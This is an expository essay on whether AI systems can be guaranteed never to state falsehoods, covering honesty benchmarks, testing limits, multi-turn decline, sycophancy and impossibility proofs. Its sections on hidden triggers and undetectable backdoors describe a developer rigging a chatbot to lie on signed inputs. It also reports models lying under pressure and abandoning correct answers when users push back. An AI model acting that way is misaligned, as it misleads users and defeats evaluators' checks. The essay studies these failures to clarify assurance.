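# Worst-case truthfulness guarantees for AI systems and the effect of restricting task scope

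## Truthfulness, guarantees and scope: the basic ideas

An AI system is worst-case truthful if it states nothing false in any conversation a person could have with it, including one designed to make it fail. A guarantee of worst-case truthfulness is a justified claim that a particular system has this property. Most of the discussion concerns large language models, which learn from huge collections of text to produce answers one word, or part of a word, at a time. They can converse fluently on almost any subject, but some of what they state is false.

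Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues (2021), in *Truthful AI*, asked what it would take to build systems that avoid such falsehoods. Writing in the time of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, they expected a system trained to be truthful to stop being truthful when the conversation moved too far from its training material, for example from scholarly questions about politics to a Twitter quarrel or number theory. Better systems would handle such shifts better. But there are so many possible conversations that it would be hard to create a system that is both broadly useful and truthful in the worst case. Guaranteeing this truthfulness would be a further challenge, but a worthwhile one, because a guarantee would help people trust AI in high-stakes applications. A footnote adds that worst-case truthfulness is easier to achieve if the system is not broadly useful and answers questions only on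 a specific set of topics.

The footnote is about achieving worst-case truthfulness, which is different from demonstrating it. A system might never state a falsehood even if nobody could show this. A narrower system should probably also be easier to check, since less can go wrong, but how much easier depends on what the narrowing removes.

### Truthful, honest and negligent

A system is truthful if its statements are true, whatever it believes. It is honest if its statements match what it believes, true or not. Evans and colleagues write the two properties as rules about every statement S:

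- Truthful: if the system states S, then S is true.
- Honest: if the system states S, then it believes S.

In practice they also call a system truthful if it only rarely states falsehoods, but a worst-case guarantee needs the strict rule that it never states one. A system that never states anything satisfies this rule, so they want developers to aim for usefulness too. The rule also leaves out much of what people ordinarily expect of a truthful speaker. For example, it allows a salesman to mention only the flattering facts.

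Evans and colleagues propose that AI systems should avoid negligent falsehoods, which are statements that AI systems of the time should have recognised as unacceptably likely to be false. They use this standard because it would be unfair to blame a system for a falsehood that no system could have spotted. In their example, an AI system that sells hats claims that the hats block almost all ultraviolet light, when they block only the UVB part. The claim is negligent if almost all other systems in the same trade would have made much more truthful claims about the hats or admitted that they did not know.

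Small changes to the hat case show how truthfulness, honesty and negligence differ. If the system believes its claim, it is honest but not truthful, and it is still negligent because its sincerity doesn't affect the comparison with other systems. If an outside laboratory forged the test results and every available source repeats them, the claim is still false, but it is not negligent because no system could have known. If the system believes the hats are useless but praises them anyway, and they turn out to do everything it claimed, its statement is true but dishonest.

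Evans and colleagues set the standard by what a system states, although human morality and law put great weight on what a liar believes. Their reasons are largely about enforcement. A developer who wanted a system that could lie with impunity could build one so opaque that nobody can tell what it believes, if it believes anything. Large systems may also have many parts, like a company whose spokeswoman sincerely repeats what her colleagues know to be false. And a rule against dishonesty can reward false beliefs. If training rewards both honesty and some profitable falsehood, a system can earn both rewards by coming to believe the falsehood.

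Later research mostly supports the worry about reading beliefs. In *The MASK Benchmark*, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) treated a model's consistent answers to neutral questions as its belief, then pressured the model to assert something else. None of the 30 models they tested was openly honest in more than 46% of cases, though some of the remaining responses were evasions rather than lies. Across 27 models, training compute correlated positively with accuracy (rank correlation 0.87) and negatively with honesty (−0.60), so a high score for factual knowledge is poor evidence of honesty. The method depends on the neutral answers reflecting the model's real beliefs. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) raises the problem that a prompt meant to induce lying may instead change what the model believes.

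More direct methods have not settled the matter. In *Did you lie?*, a study from the UK's AI Security Institute, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) built 13 test models with hidden beliefs, confirmed those beliefs in the models' written-out reasoning, and tried four lie detectors. When prompts had pushed models into lying, all four detectors did better on more capable models. But the researchers conclude that current detectors cannot support high-confidence claims about what a model believes, and a guarantee of honesty would require such claims.

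A drawback of choosing truthfulness is that somebody has to know what is true. That drawback is worth accepting for a train timetable. It is much less clearly worth accepting for the effect of minimum wages on employment, where Evans and colleagues would penalise only overconfident statements. The difficulty of judging truth varies enormously with the subject, which is a reason to restrict scope separate from the number of conversations.

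### Average case and worst case

Two imaginary systems answer questions about medicine doses. System A gives one false answer in 10,000 when questions arrive at random. All of its errors come from a single phrasing, which asks for a child's dose in teaspoons, and it always answers that phrasing with ten times the safe amount. System B errs on one question in 100, but it never misses the right dose by more than 2%.

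System A makes errors a hundred times less often, but it is wrong every time for a parent who measures in teaspoons. Evans and colleagues discuss judging a system both by the average number of negligent falsehoods over some mix of inputs and by the worst falsehood that a determined search can find.

One proposal tries to account for severity in the average. It gives each claim an accuracy score between 0 and 1 and defines the claim's badness as (1 − accuracy)ᵃ, so a higher *a* puts more weight on severe falsehoods. If System A's overdoses have an accuracy of 0 and System B's slips have an accuracy of 0.9, System A's average badness is 0.0001 for every *a*. System B's is 0.01 × 0.1ᵃ, which is 0.001 when *a* is 1, 0.0001 when *a* is 2, and 0.00001 when *a* is 3. System B is therefore worse when *a* is below 2 and better when *a* is above 2, so the ranking depends on the evaluator's choice of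 *a*.

No choice of *a* removes the dependence on the mix of questions. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (Amer, Kinczel and Long, 2026) gives a lower bound on expected loss for safeguards that face an adversary. If a fraction α of all uses comes from an adversary, who obtains a forbidden output with probability σ, and each such output causes a loss of at least λ, then the expected loss per use is at least α × σ × λ, however small the average error in ordinary use. Suppose that one user in 1,000 knows about the teaspoons and wants a false answer. For System A, σ is 1, so the bound is 0.001 × λ, ten times the loss that the original error rate would suggest.

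System B is not worst-case truthful either, because a dose that is 2% off is still false. It has a weaker worst-case property, a limit on how wrong it can be. Evans and colleagues thought that a ban on negligent falsehoods in the worst case might be infeasible, and they looked for weaker properties that could hold on every input, such as never lying to cover up an earlier mistake.

Real models can fail the way System A does. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) tested each prompt three times on each model. No failures occurred in 81.7% of the prompt-model pairs, while a small group of pairs produced most of the failures, and several prompts failed all three times. These were safety failures rather than truthfulness failures, but they were concentrated in the same way. Jones, Tong and colleagues add in *Forecasting Rare Language Model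 Behaviors* (2025) that a model can look safe in a small trial and still reveal dangerous information once it handles billions of requests.

### The five parts of a guarantee

To be definite, a claim that a system is guaranteed truthful must state the permitted inputs, the property promised, the allowed probability of failure, the assumptions, and the evidence, which may be a proof, a test or an argument. The table starts with one guarantee for a town library's assistant that answers questions about opening hours, then changes a single part at a time.

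| Part | Original guarantee | Changed part | Effect of the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted inputs | Any question about opening hours, in any wording | Questions that visitors asked last month | A new wording falls outside the promise |
| Property | Every time stated is correct | Every time stated appears in the library's calendar | A time from the wrong day now passes |
| Probability | No failures at all | At most one wrong answer in 1,000 | One unlucky wording may fail every time |
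| Assumptions | The calendar is correct | The calendar is correct and visitors do not try to mislead the assistant | A hostile visitor voids the promise |
| Evidence | A proof about the program | 10,000 test questions without an error | The promise becomes an estimate about questions like those in the test |

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) divides the work similarly, into a world model (a mathematical description of how the system affects its surroundings), a specification of what is acceptable, and a verifier that produces the evidence. In this scheme, a guarantee may be a proof that the system meets the specification on all inputs, or a reliable upper limit on the probability that it does not. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) allows the same two forms and adds that a guarantee may cover only some modules of a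 system. Amer and colleagues want anyone who offers an assurance to distinguish between what they have proved, what they have measured, and what they only expect.

A rigorous guarantee can be narrow. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026), for example, studies the chance that a model gives a harmful answer to one fixed prompt. Models choose their words partly at random, so the same prompt can produce many harmless answers and then a harmful one. A standard statistical method, the Clopper–Pearson interval, uses repeated samples to bound the chance of harm. If all *n* sampled answers are harmless, that chance is at most 1 − (α/2)^(1/*n*), with confidence 1 − α. At 99% confidence, the bound is about 0.53% after 1,000 harmless answers and about 0.053% after 10,000, and no finite number of samples brings it to zero.

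That promise involves two probabilities, the chance of a harmful answer and the chance that the bound itself is mistaken. It covers a single prompt under fixed model settings, so it no longer applies if the user changes one word of the prompt or changes the settings. In one of their examples, sampling at a lower "temperature" (less randomness in the choice of words) produced no harmful answers, while the same model and prompt produced four at a higher temperature. "Harmful" here means whatever a chosen classifier or human moderator labels harmful, and a bound on falsehood would need a comparable judge of truth.

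The assumptions behind a guarantee are the easiest part of it to overlook. Dalrymple and colleagues describe a self-driving car that covers a million miles without its test driver having to intervene. Its failure rate is then probably below one in a million miles, but only while conditions stay the same, and other drivers may become more aggressive once they are used to such cars. An argument based on a system's design can fail just as easily if its assumptions are false. If two safeguards each fail at most once in 1,000 cases, and their failures are independent, both fail together at most once in a million cases. But if they share a flaw, they may fail together as often as once in 1,000 cases.

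A proof that a system behaves correctly is a guarantee only if its assumptions hold. Dalrymple and colleagues consider a system proved to behave correctly over *n* steps, in a world model that is wrong with probability at most ε at each step. The proof then supports a real-world success probability of at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. If ε is one in 1,000, this lower bound is about 90% over 100 steps and about 37% over 1,000.

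### Three ways to restrict scope

*Truthful AI* mentions restricting scope by topic in the footnote. Elsewhere it includes two other kinds of restriction, by type of claim and by source, and each affects a different part of the guarantee.

A railway's enquiry assistant that discusses only trains has a restricted topic. This reduces the permitted inputs, or at least the inputs that get a definite answer. Passengers can still type anything, so something has to recognise off-topic questions. Evans and colleagues see the same difficulty in a system that stops responding whenever a conversation becomes unfamiliar, since it must detect every such change without constant false alarms. Restricting the topic also doesn't restrict how questions are worded. System A handled only medicine doses, and a single phrasing was still enough to make it fail.

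Scope can also be restricted by kind of claim rather than by subject. A household assistant might discuss mortgages, recipes and bathroom tiles but state only sums that a second program can redo, so its claims can be checked even though its subjects vary widely. Evans and colleagues imagine a system that makes only straightforwardly verifiable statements and serves its users like a knowledgeable journalist. Asked about the minimum wage, it could report every survey of economists without giving its own answer. It could still choose surveys selectively, though the researchers hope that follow-up questions would reduce the bias.

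A pharmacy's AI assistant that answers only from the leaflets in the medicine boxes has a restricted source. Its builders can most directly promise that its answers agree with the leaflets, but they have to assume that the leaflets are true. Evans and colleagues observe that retrieving facts from reliable texts shifts much of the problem to writing those texts, which they think may be a helpful way to divide it. They also note that a system is less useful if it refuses every question that isn't very close to its source.

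A single product can combine these restrictions. A railway assistant that only reads out departure times from the official timetable has all three, so it can make few errors other than matching the passenger's question to the wrong line.

### Why people want a guarantee, and the harm of rare errors

A listener who cannot tell an AI system's true statements from its false ones will sometimes be deceived if they believe everything, and will lose the true answers if they disbelieve everything. They could check each statement, but this can take a lot of work, especially when the underlying data are hard to obtain or there are very many statements. Guarantees, and high standards generally, are attractive because people could rely on what a system states without checking it themselves.

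Evans and colleagues raise an objection to this. People who distrust AI statements rarely risk much on them. If standards of truthfulness make people more trusting while a few falsehoods still get through, the remaining falsehoods may do more damage than the larger number did before. They reply that total harm would plausibly still fall, because frequent small harms can outweigh rare large ones. They add that people can still take extra precautions when the stakes are high, by verifying the answer or placing further constraints on the system.

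The first reply holds under some conditions but not others. Suppose a system's error rate falls from one in 100 to one in 10,000. At the old rate, users checked their answers and caught 95% of the errors, so they acted on five false answers in every 10,000. At the new rate, they check nothing and act on one. If the decisions are the same, harm falls to a fifth of its previous level. If greater trust leads people to use the system for decisions with ten times as much at stake, harm doubles.

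The second reply is sounder, but it loses part of the benefit, since much of the reason for wanting trustworthy systems was to avoid having to check them. How much is lost depends on how precisely the guarantee states its scope. A pharmacist who knows that it covers only adult doses from the current leaflet can skip checking those and still check the dose for the child.

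## The number of possible conversations and the limits of testing

Evans and colleagues call the space of possible conversations vast but give no figure. Language models process text as tokens, which are common words, pieces of rarer words, and punctuation marks. If a model's vocabulary has 100,000 tokens, each position in a message can hold any of them, so there are 100,000¹⁰⁰, or 10⁵⁰⁰, different messages of exactly 100 tokens, the length of a short paragraph. By comparison, the observable universe contains roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms.

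Almost all of these messages are gibberish, because most tokens make no sense after most others. "How much paracetamol can I" might continue with "take" or "give", but is unlikely to continue with "Belgium". There are still far too many meaningful messages to list. If a writer had just two sensible choices for each token, there would be 2¹⁰⁰ messages, or about 10³⁰. A computer that checked a billion of them every second would need about 40 trillion years.

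Restricting an assistant to a narrow topic doesn't necessarily leave few enough possible conversations to test them all. Suppose that a parent's question mentions one of 1,000 medicines, one of 200 ages in months, one of 50 weights, one of 1,000 other medicines that the child takes, and one of 1,000 illnesses, in any of 100 phrasings. That makes 10¹⁵ possible questions, and a computer that checked a million a second would take about 32 years to check them all. Each further message multiplies the total, so three such messages in a row give 10⁴⁵ possible sequences. This count leaves out the assistant's replies, which can vary even when the user's messages stay the same.

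### From a vast space to no guarantee

The count suggests a short argument against any guarantee of truthfulness:

1. The number of possible conversations is vast.
2. Testers can try only a tiny fraction of them.
3. The system may fail in a conversation that nobody has tried.
4. Therefore, nobody can guarantee that it never fails.

Evans and colleagues, however, hope that developers who understood a system's internal workings could rule out failures in situations that no test had covered.

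That hope points to the gap in the argument. "May fail" can mean that the test results don't rule out a failure, which is true of any system with untested inputs. The conclusion requires the stronger claim that a failure can't be ruled out even with everything people know about the system. People often know more about a system than its test results.

An adder is a circuit in a computer's processor that adds two whole numbers. If each number has 64 binary digits (bits), there are 2¹²⁸ possible pairs, or about 3.4 × 10³⁸. Testing them all at a billion pairs a second would take about 10²² years. But an engineer can prove in a few lines that a standard design gives the right sum for every pair.

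The simplest design adds the way people do on paper, one column at a time from the right. Every column has an identical cell. The cell in column *i* takes one bit from each number, aᵢ and bᵢ, and the carry cᵢ from the column before. It produces a sum bit sᵢ and a new carry cᵢ₊₁. The cell works correctly if

aᵢ + bᵢ + cᵢ = sᵢ + 2cᵢ₊₁.

Three bits have only eight combinations, so the engineer can check them all. The rest of the proof shows that if the result is right up to one column, it is right up to the next. Suppose that after *i* columns, the sum bits so far plus 2ⁱ × cᵢ equal the total of the last *i* bits of both numbers. The next two bits each have place value 2ⁱ, so multiplying the cell's equation by 2ⁱ shows that the same statement holds after *i* + 1 columns. It holds at the start, when there are no columns and no carry, so it holds after all 64.

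Eight checks and a little algebra thus cover 10³⁸ inputs. This works because the adder has a specification that gives the right answer for any pair of numbers, and a regular structure that makes the whole circuit correct if one small part is correct.

Nobody has written down which replies are acceptable for every possible message in open conversation, and on many subjects nobody could. A language model also has no known division into small parts whose correctness would add up to truthful answers. This makes it hard to infer from a tested question how the model will answer an untested one. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) describes a similar problem with ordinary software. A bridge that holds a 40-tonne lorry will presumably hold a 30-tonne one, but software has no such continuity and fails on specific, non-obvious combinations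 of events.

A small number of inputs is no help if the specification is missing. A system that accepts only the question "Is there life on Jupiter's moon Europa?" has one possible input, and nobody can currently guarantee that a yes or a no would be true. Restricting scope therefore helps mainly when it supplies a specification or a structure that someone can check. Reducing the count is enough by itself only if so few inputs remain that people can check every answer, as with an assistant that offers a menu of 20 fixed questions. (There are also mathematical proofs that some false answers are unavoidable, but they rest on other premises than the size of the space.)

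Littlewood and Strigini point out that a proof may contain a mistake, and that it applies to a formal description of a product rather than to the product itself. The proof about the adder, for example, does not cover a chip with a broken wire. In 1993 they thought that proofs might one day give practically complete assurance for software that solves small, well-understood problems, but that no such problems yet existed. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), they found that the tools had improved, but that nobody was collecting data on how often a "proved" property turned out to be false.

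### What a clean test run supports

Without a proof, testers can still estimate how often a system fails. Suppose it fails in a fraction *p* of users' conversations, and testers draw *n* of those conversations at random. The chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)ⁿ. If testers see none, they can rule out, at the usual 95% confidence level, any *p* for which that chance is below 5%. The upper bound on *p* therefore solves (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. For large *n*, the bound is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Nazeri and colleagues use the same kind of reasoning to bound the chance of harm from a single prompt.

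After 3,000 clean tests, testers can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below one in 1,000. To show that it is below one in a billion, they need about three billion clean tests. If one of n tests fails, the bound rises from 3/n to about 4.7/n. If the developers then repair the system, the earlier results no longer apply exactly, since a repair can introduce a new fault.

A service that handles a billion conversations a day, with a one-in-a-billion chance of failure in each, has a 63% chance of at least one failure on any given day. Statistical methods can support useful promises about typical questions, but not a worst-case guarantee.

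Aviation engineers reached this limit long ago. Civil aircraft were commonly required to have less than one catastrophic failure condition in a billion hours of operation. Littlewood and Strigini note that even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, also published in 1993, Butler and Finelli considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Testers running ten copies side by side would wait about 114,000 years, on average, for the first failure.

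Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar result by a different argument. An observer who starts with no opinion about a program and sees it run for *t* hours without failing should give even odds that it will run for another *t* hours without failing. To give even odds of a billion more hours without failure, the observer must first watch a billion such hours. Anyone who claims that much reliability after a shorter test is relying on what they believed beforehand.

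Chatbots are easier to test than aircraft in one way, because developers can run many conversations at once. At a cent each, three billion conversations would cost $30 million, which a large company could afford. By 2011, Littlewood and Strigini had noticed that cheaper computing made very long simulated tests feasible for some systems. They added that the main doubts are then about other things, such as whether the testing equipment and the judge of correct answers can be trusted.

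Judging errors are a serious problem when testing a chatbot. In *HalluHard*, Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026) built an automatic judge that looks up the sources a model cites and reads them in full. It agreed with human annotators 87.9% of the time on whether a source supported a claim, while the two humans agreed with each other 92.5% of the time. It was the best of the three automatic judges compared, but it is far less reliable than a one-in-a-billion claim requires.

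The effect of a judge's errors depends on their type. A judge that misses half of all falsehoods at random only doubles the number of tests needed. But if it misses every instance of a particular falsehood, perhaps because it makes the same mistake as the model, no number of tests will reveal that falsehood. A judge that wrongly rejects 1% of good answers would produce about 30 million false alarms in three billion tests, and people would have to review them before concluding that the tests had found no falsehoods.

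### Testers who are not like users

The 3/n rule also requires the tests to be representative, which Evans and colleagues doubt is achievable for general conversation. Each test has to be interactive, so using human testers would be slow and expensive. Automated testers would be cheaper, but if they behaved differently from people, a system might be truthful during certification and then lie to real users. Human testers would have to behave exactly as normal users do, which Evans and colleagues think could be feasible for highly structured tasks such as customer service.

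The medicine assistant described earlier always gives ten times the safe dose when a parent asks in teaspoons. If the testers are nurses who always use millilitres, it can pass three billion tests without a failure. The bound of one in a billion is then correct for nurses but badly wrong for parents. Littlewood and Strigini make the same point about older software. It was well known that the same operating system could be much more reliable at one site than at another, and nobody knew how to predict a program's reliability in one environment from tests in another.

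Evans and colleagues suggest adding checks after release, when the conversations come from real users rather than testers. Evaluators could search each system's first few hundred conversations for falsehoods, if the users consent. But finding no falsehoods in 300 conversations would show only that the failure rate is probably below about 1%. The sample would also leave out later users, including any who try to make the system fail.

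### What happens over many turns

Tests made up of single questions are also unrepresentative because models often do worse in longer conversations. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) split each of 600 instructions from existing tests into pieces. In one arithmetic problem, the user first asks only when Jay will be ready for a snowball fight. Later messages give the number of snowballs he needs, how fast he makes them, and how fast they melt. The researchers simulated more than 200,000 conversations with 15 models across six kinds of task, including programming, arithmetic and summarising documents.

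The models' average score fell by 39% when the pieces arrived one at a time. When the researchers put all the pieces into a single message, the models kept about 95% of their original score, so splitting had lost little information. Models tended to guess at missing details, propose a full solution too early, and keep relying on it after new information arrived.

The most important result for testing is that the models became less consistent. The team ran each conversation ten times and compared a model's good runs with its bad runs on the same instruction. Scores in the good runs fell by only 16%, but the gap between good and bad runs more than doubled, to about 50 points out of 100. One successful conversation is therefore weak evidence that the next will succeed, even if the user supplies the same facts. A gap of around 30 points remained in the two models tested with randomness set to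 its minimum.

*What If LLMs Ate Their Words* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) repeated the comparison with five newer models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Grok 4.5. All five still did worse when information arrived in pieces, scoring 0.137 to 0.224 lower on a scale from 0 to 1. The model that scored best on complete instructions did not have the smallest drop.

Li and colleagues also tested whether a model's own earlier replies partly caused its failures. They replaced each earlier reply in finished conversations with the word "Acknowledged" and had the model write its last answer again. On tasks with a clear right answer, this corrected 303 of 595 failures but turned 195 of 1,329 successes into failures. Some of these changes may be ordinary variation between runs, though a smaller check on one model found that the edits helped more than rerunning it without them. A test that varies only the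 user's messages therefore misses part of what determines the next answer.

Training can reduce the loss. In *Found in Conversation* (2026), a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, improved from 44.7% to 71.7% on split instructions after it was trained to wait for the full request before answering. Access to documents helps less. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) studied systems that look up sources before they answer, and every lookup method still did worse on average when the question arrived in pieces.

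These experiments mostly measure whether a model completes a task, which is related to truthfulness but different from it, since a clumsy summary can be entirely true. Fan and colleagues come closer to measuring falsehood. They wrote 950 opening questions on law, research papers, medical guidelines and programming, and had another model ask two follow-up questions in each conversation. The tested models had to cite sources for their factual claims. A claim counted as a hallucination if the source did not exist or did not fully support it, so some claims counted as hallucinations may have been true but badly sourced. The best system tested, Claude Opus 4.5 with web search, had an average hallucination rate of 30.2%.

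In law, research and medicine, hallucinations became more common in later turns, seemingly in part because models repeat their own mistakes. In the research conversations, between about 4% and 20% of the false references from the first turn reappeared later, depending on the model. In programming, hallucinations became less common. Fan and colleagues noticed that the programming conversations started with broad requests and then narrowed to fixing one function or handling one special case, which gave the models less opportunity to invent things. This is modest evidence that narrower requests produce fewer errors, although the researchers did not vary the breadth of requests independently.

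Other measurements show less clearly whether longer conversations produce more falsehoods. *KnowMT-Bench* (2025) compared single questions with longer exchanges for 13 models. Twelve included fewer relevant facts in the longer exchanges, and the drop was statistically significant for nine. The increase in hallucinations was significant for only three, partly because hallucinations were rare in both settings. Omitting a fact makes an answer less useful but not false, so the drop in relevant facts bears less on truthfulness.

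*ThReadMed-QA* (2026) uses real patients' questions and their follow-ups. GPT-5's average score fell from 75.2 on the first question to 59.0 on the third, and GPT-4o's fell from 58.2 to 50.2. The length of the conversation may not explain the whole drop, because real follow-up questions may be harder than opening ones. Either way, a score on opening questions alone would overstate how often patients get a good answer.

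### When the user pushes back

Users also tell a model that its answer is wrong. In *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026), this pushback turned correct answers into wrong ones 41.8% of the time in one model and 43.1% in the other, but turned wrong answers into correct ones only 12.5% and 14.0% of the time. A follow-up with eight models, *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (2026), found that this imbalance shrinks as models grow. The two rates were about equal in models with seven to eight billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), which contradicted the study's prediction.

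Pushback can lower a model's accuracy even when it reverses right and wrong answers at the same rate. If a model gets 900 of 1,000 questions right and pushback reverses 20% of both its right and its wrong answers, the model loses 180 correct answers and gains 20.

Much larger models respond in very different ways. *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (Huang and Zhang, 2026) reports about 760,000 short replays with 11 leading commercial models. Each replay contained a question, the model's answer, one line of pushback and a request to answer again. A matching replay left out the pushback, so that its effect could be separated from ordinary variation in the model's answers.

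Six of the models also answered arithmetic questions, where a change of answer is clearly an improvement or a mistake. Claude Sonnet 4.6 often responded to pushback by redoing the calculation. The share of its replies with visible working rose from 15% to between 70% and 91% under four of the six polite forms of pushback, and most of those replies ended with the right answer. Claude Haiku 4.5 usually changed its answer without visible working. When the user stated a contrary opinion, it gave up correct answers 16.5 percentage points more often than wrong ones. Both models ran with extended reasoning off or at a minimum, so the results may not apply to products that reason at length before they answer.

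The wording of the pushback also mattered. On 240 moral questions, which measure changes of mind rather than accuracy, how models ranked for giving way to a contrary opinion was almost unrelated to how they ranked for giving way to a bare challenge (average correlation −0.01). GPT-5 mini's verdicts shifted by 38.1 percentage points when the user stated a fairly confident opinion but by only 4.7 when the user mildly questioned the answer, so a developer who tested only mild questioning would have thought the model very steady.

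Ordinary accuracy is also a poor guide to whether a model will keep a correct answer when challenged. *Who Flips?* (2026) found large differences among seven leading models in how often counter-arguments made them abandon correct answers, even when their accuracy was similar. Most such tests use only a few rounds of pushback. *SPINE* (2026) allows up to 25 turns and writes each new challenge in response to the model's last reply, as a persistent user would. This is more realistic, but each challenge then depends on everything the model has written so far, so the number of possible dialogues again multiplies with each turn.

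### Hidden triggers

Failures can also be deliberate. Evans and colleagues warn that a developer might build a system that seems reliably truthful but lies under a special condition, such as when a lie would greatly benefit the developer. They compare this to the Volkswagen emissions scandal, in which software in diesel cars recognised official tests and reduced emissions only during them.

The trigger could be a particular sequence of ten tokens. A random ten-token sequence would match it once in 10⁵⁰ attempts, and ordinary users would almost never type it. Three billion clean tests on ordinary conversations would correctly bound the failure rate in those conversations, but anyone who knew the trigger could still make the system lie whenever they liked.

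Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues showed in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) that a trigger can be practically impossible to find by testing, even for testers who suspect there is one. They studied classifiers, which sort inputs into categories, such as loan applications to approve or refuse. A dishonest developer can use a digital signature scheme to add a backdoor, a secret way to change the classifier's decision. In such a scheme, only the holder of a secret key can sign a message, but anyone can check the signature. The altered classifier behaves normally unless its input carries a valid signature. A tester who can only submit inputs and read outputs would have to forge a signature to see the difference.

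This result applies to any machine learning model, but it relies on the standard cryptographic assumption that nobody can feasibly forge signatures. It also assumes that the tester sees only inputs and outputs. Someone who could read the whole program might notice the part that checks signatures. Goldwasser and colleagues have a second result for testers with full access to the finished model and its training data. In this case, the developer uses the prescribed training method and data, and tampers only with the random numbers used in training. This second result covers only certain learning methods based on random features, which are much simpler than training a large language model.

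The first result is therefore more relevant to chatbots. A developer could put a signature check in front of a truthful chatbot and send signed messages to a second chatbot that lies. Testers would not discover this through conversations alone, however many they held.

A proof could expose an adder that gave a wrong sum for one secret pair of numbers, without the engineer having to guess the pair. Such an adder could not be a plain chain of correct cells, so the proof would fail wherever the design departed from that chain.

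Even then, users need to know that they are talking to the system the evaluators examined. Evans and colleagues know of no general way to verify software running on someone else's computer without trusting some part of that computer or its software. They instead suggest occasional audits of developers, with severe penalties for anyone who deploys a different system from the one that passed.

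## Proofs that some false answers are unavoidable

The number of conversations doesn't by itself rule out a guarantee, but several theorems appear to. *Hallucination is Inevitable* (Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli, 2024) proved that every language model, whatever its design or training data, gives false answers about some possible truth. *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (Suzuki, He and colleagues, 2025) strengthened the theorem and then argued that it cannot explain the failures people meet in practice.

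### A truth that defeats every system

For this proof, a system is any program that takes a text as its question, always finishes, and always gives the same answer to the same question. Systems, questions and answers are all finite texts, so a mathematician can put each of these three sets in an infinite numbered list.

The proof by Suzuki and colleagues then defines a truth by picking one correct answer for each question. For Question 1, it is the first answer on the list that System 1 doesn't give. For Question 2, it is the first answer that neither System 1 nor System 2 gives. In general, the correct answer to Question *i* is the first one that none of the first *i* systems gives. One always exists because *i* systems give at most *i* different answers and the list is infinite.

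The table shows the method with only three systems. The numbers are the positions of answers on the list.

| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 | Question 4 | Question 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| System 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| System 3 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Correct answer | 2 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

System 2 happens to be right about Question 1, and System 3 about Question 2, but all three are wrong from Question 3 onwards. In the full list, the answer to Question 4 must also differ from System 4's, and so on. System *k* is therefore wrong about Question *k* and every later question, so every system gives infinitely many wrong answers.

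Mathematicians call this a diagonal argument because the simplest version contradicts only the entries on the table's diagonal: System 1 on Question 1, System 2 on Question 2, and so on. Training a model further, having it check its own answers, or having several models vote does not avoid the problem, because the result is still a single program on the list.

No program can compute the truth that Suzuki and colleagues define, because that program would be on the list and would have to give an answer different from its own. Xu and colleagues have a version in which a program can compute the truth, but a single truth then guarantees false answers only from a group of systems that another program can list. One such group contains every system whose running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length, and they place all existing language models in it.

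*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (Mohsin, Umer and colleagues, 2025) gives a more natural example than a truth built to contradict every system. It uses the halting problem, the task of determining whether a given computer program will eventually finish or run forever. Suppose a system always answered yes or no and was wrong about only finitely many programs. Adding a table of corrections for those programs would produce a system that solves the halting problem. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do that, so every system that always answers yes or no is wrong about infinitely many programs.

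### Which premises real questions satisfy

The diagonal argument requires a definite answer to every question and counts only one answer as correct, so "I don't know" is an error. Bowen Xu (2025), in *Hallucination is Inevitable for LLMs with the Open World Assumption*, objects that admitting ignorance is not a false answer, and that one fact usually has many correct wordings. The first objection also applies to the halting problem, where a system can say that it cannot tell whether a program halts.

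Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli accept that a system may decline to answer. They add that if it answers any question outside its training data, that answer would be wrong under some possible ground truth. This is correct, but it shows only that the training data don't logically determine the answer. The answer may still be true in the actual world, and people may have other grounds for trusting it.

The argument also requires infinitely many questions, but real systems accept messages only up to some length, so the number of possible questions is finite. Bowen Xu points out that enough data would then include every case, and a system could in theory avoid all errors. For any finite set of questions, there is a program that stores all the right answers in a table.

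But a perfect table can exist without anyone knowing how to fill it in. If a system handles only programs of up to 1,000 characters, one of the possible tables correctly lists which of them halt, but there may be no practical way to find out which one. The table would also be far too long to write out, even for messages no longer than a short paragraph. Limiting the system to a finite set of questions avoids this proof of impossibility, but it makes a guarantee practical only when the set is small or follows a rule.

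The third premise is that the truth can be anything. The proof defines the truth based on every system's answers, so that it contradicts them. A library's opening hours, by contrast, don't depend on what chatbots answer. A short program can add any two whole numbers correctly, so it is right about infinitely many questions. Even the halting problem is easy for programs without loops or other repetition, because they always finish.

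A system can sometimes succeed even if its developers know only that the truth follows some rule on a list. Suppose a program can run every rule on the list, and the system sees the right answers to questions one at a time, with every question eventually appearing. The system always uses the first rule that fits the examples so far. Each wrong rule ahead of the true one eventually contradicts an example, so after finitely many examples the system settles on a rule that is right about everything. Suzuki and colleagues trace this kind of result to E. Mark Gold's 1967 work. They do not rely on it for natural language, because nobody can show that the truth about all possible questions belongs to such a list, or even that a program could compute it.

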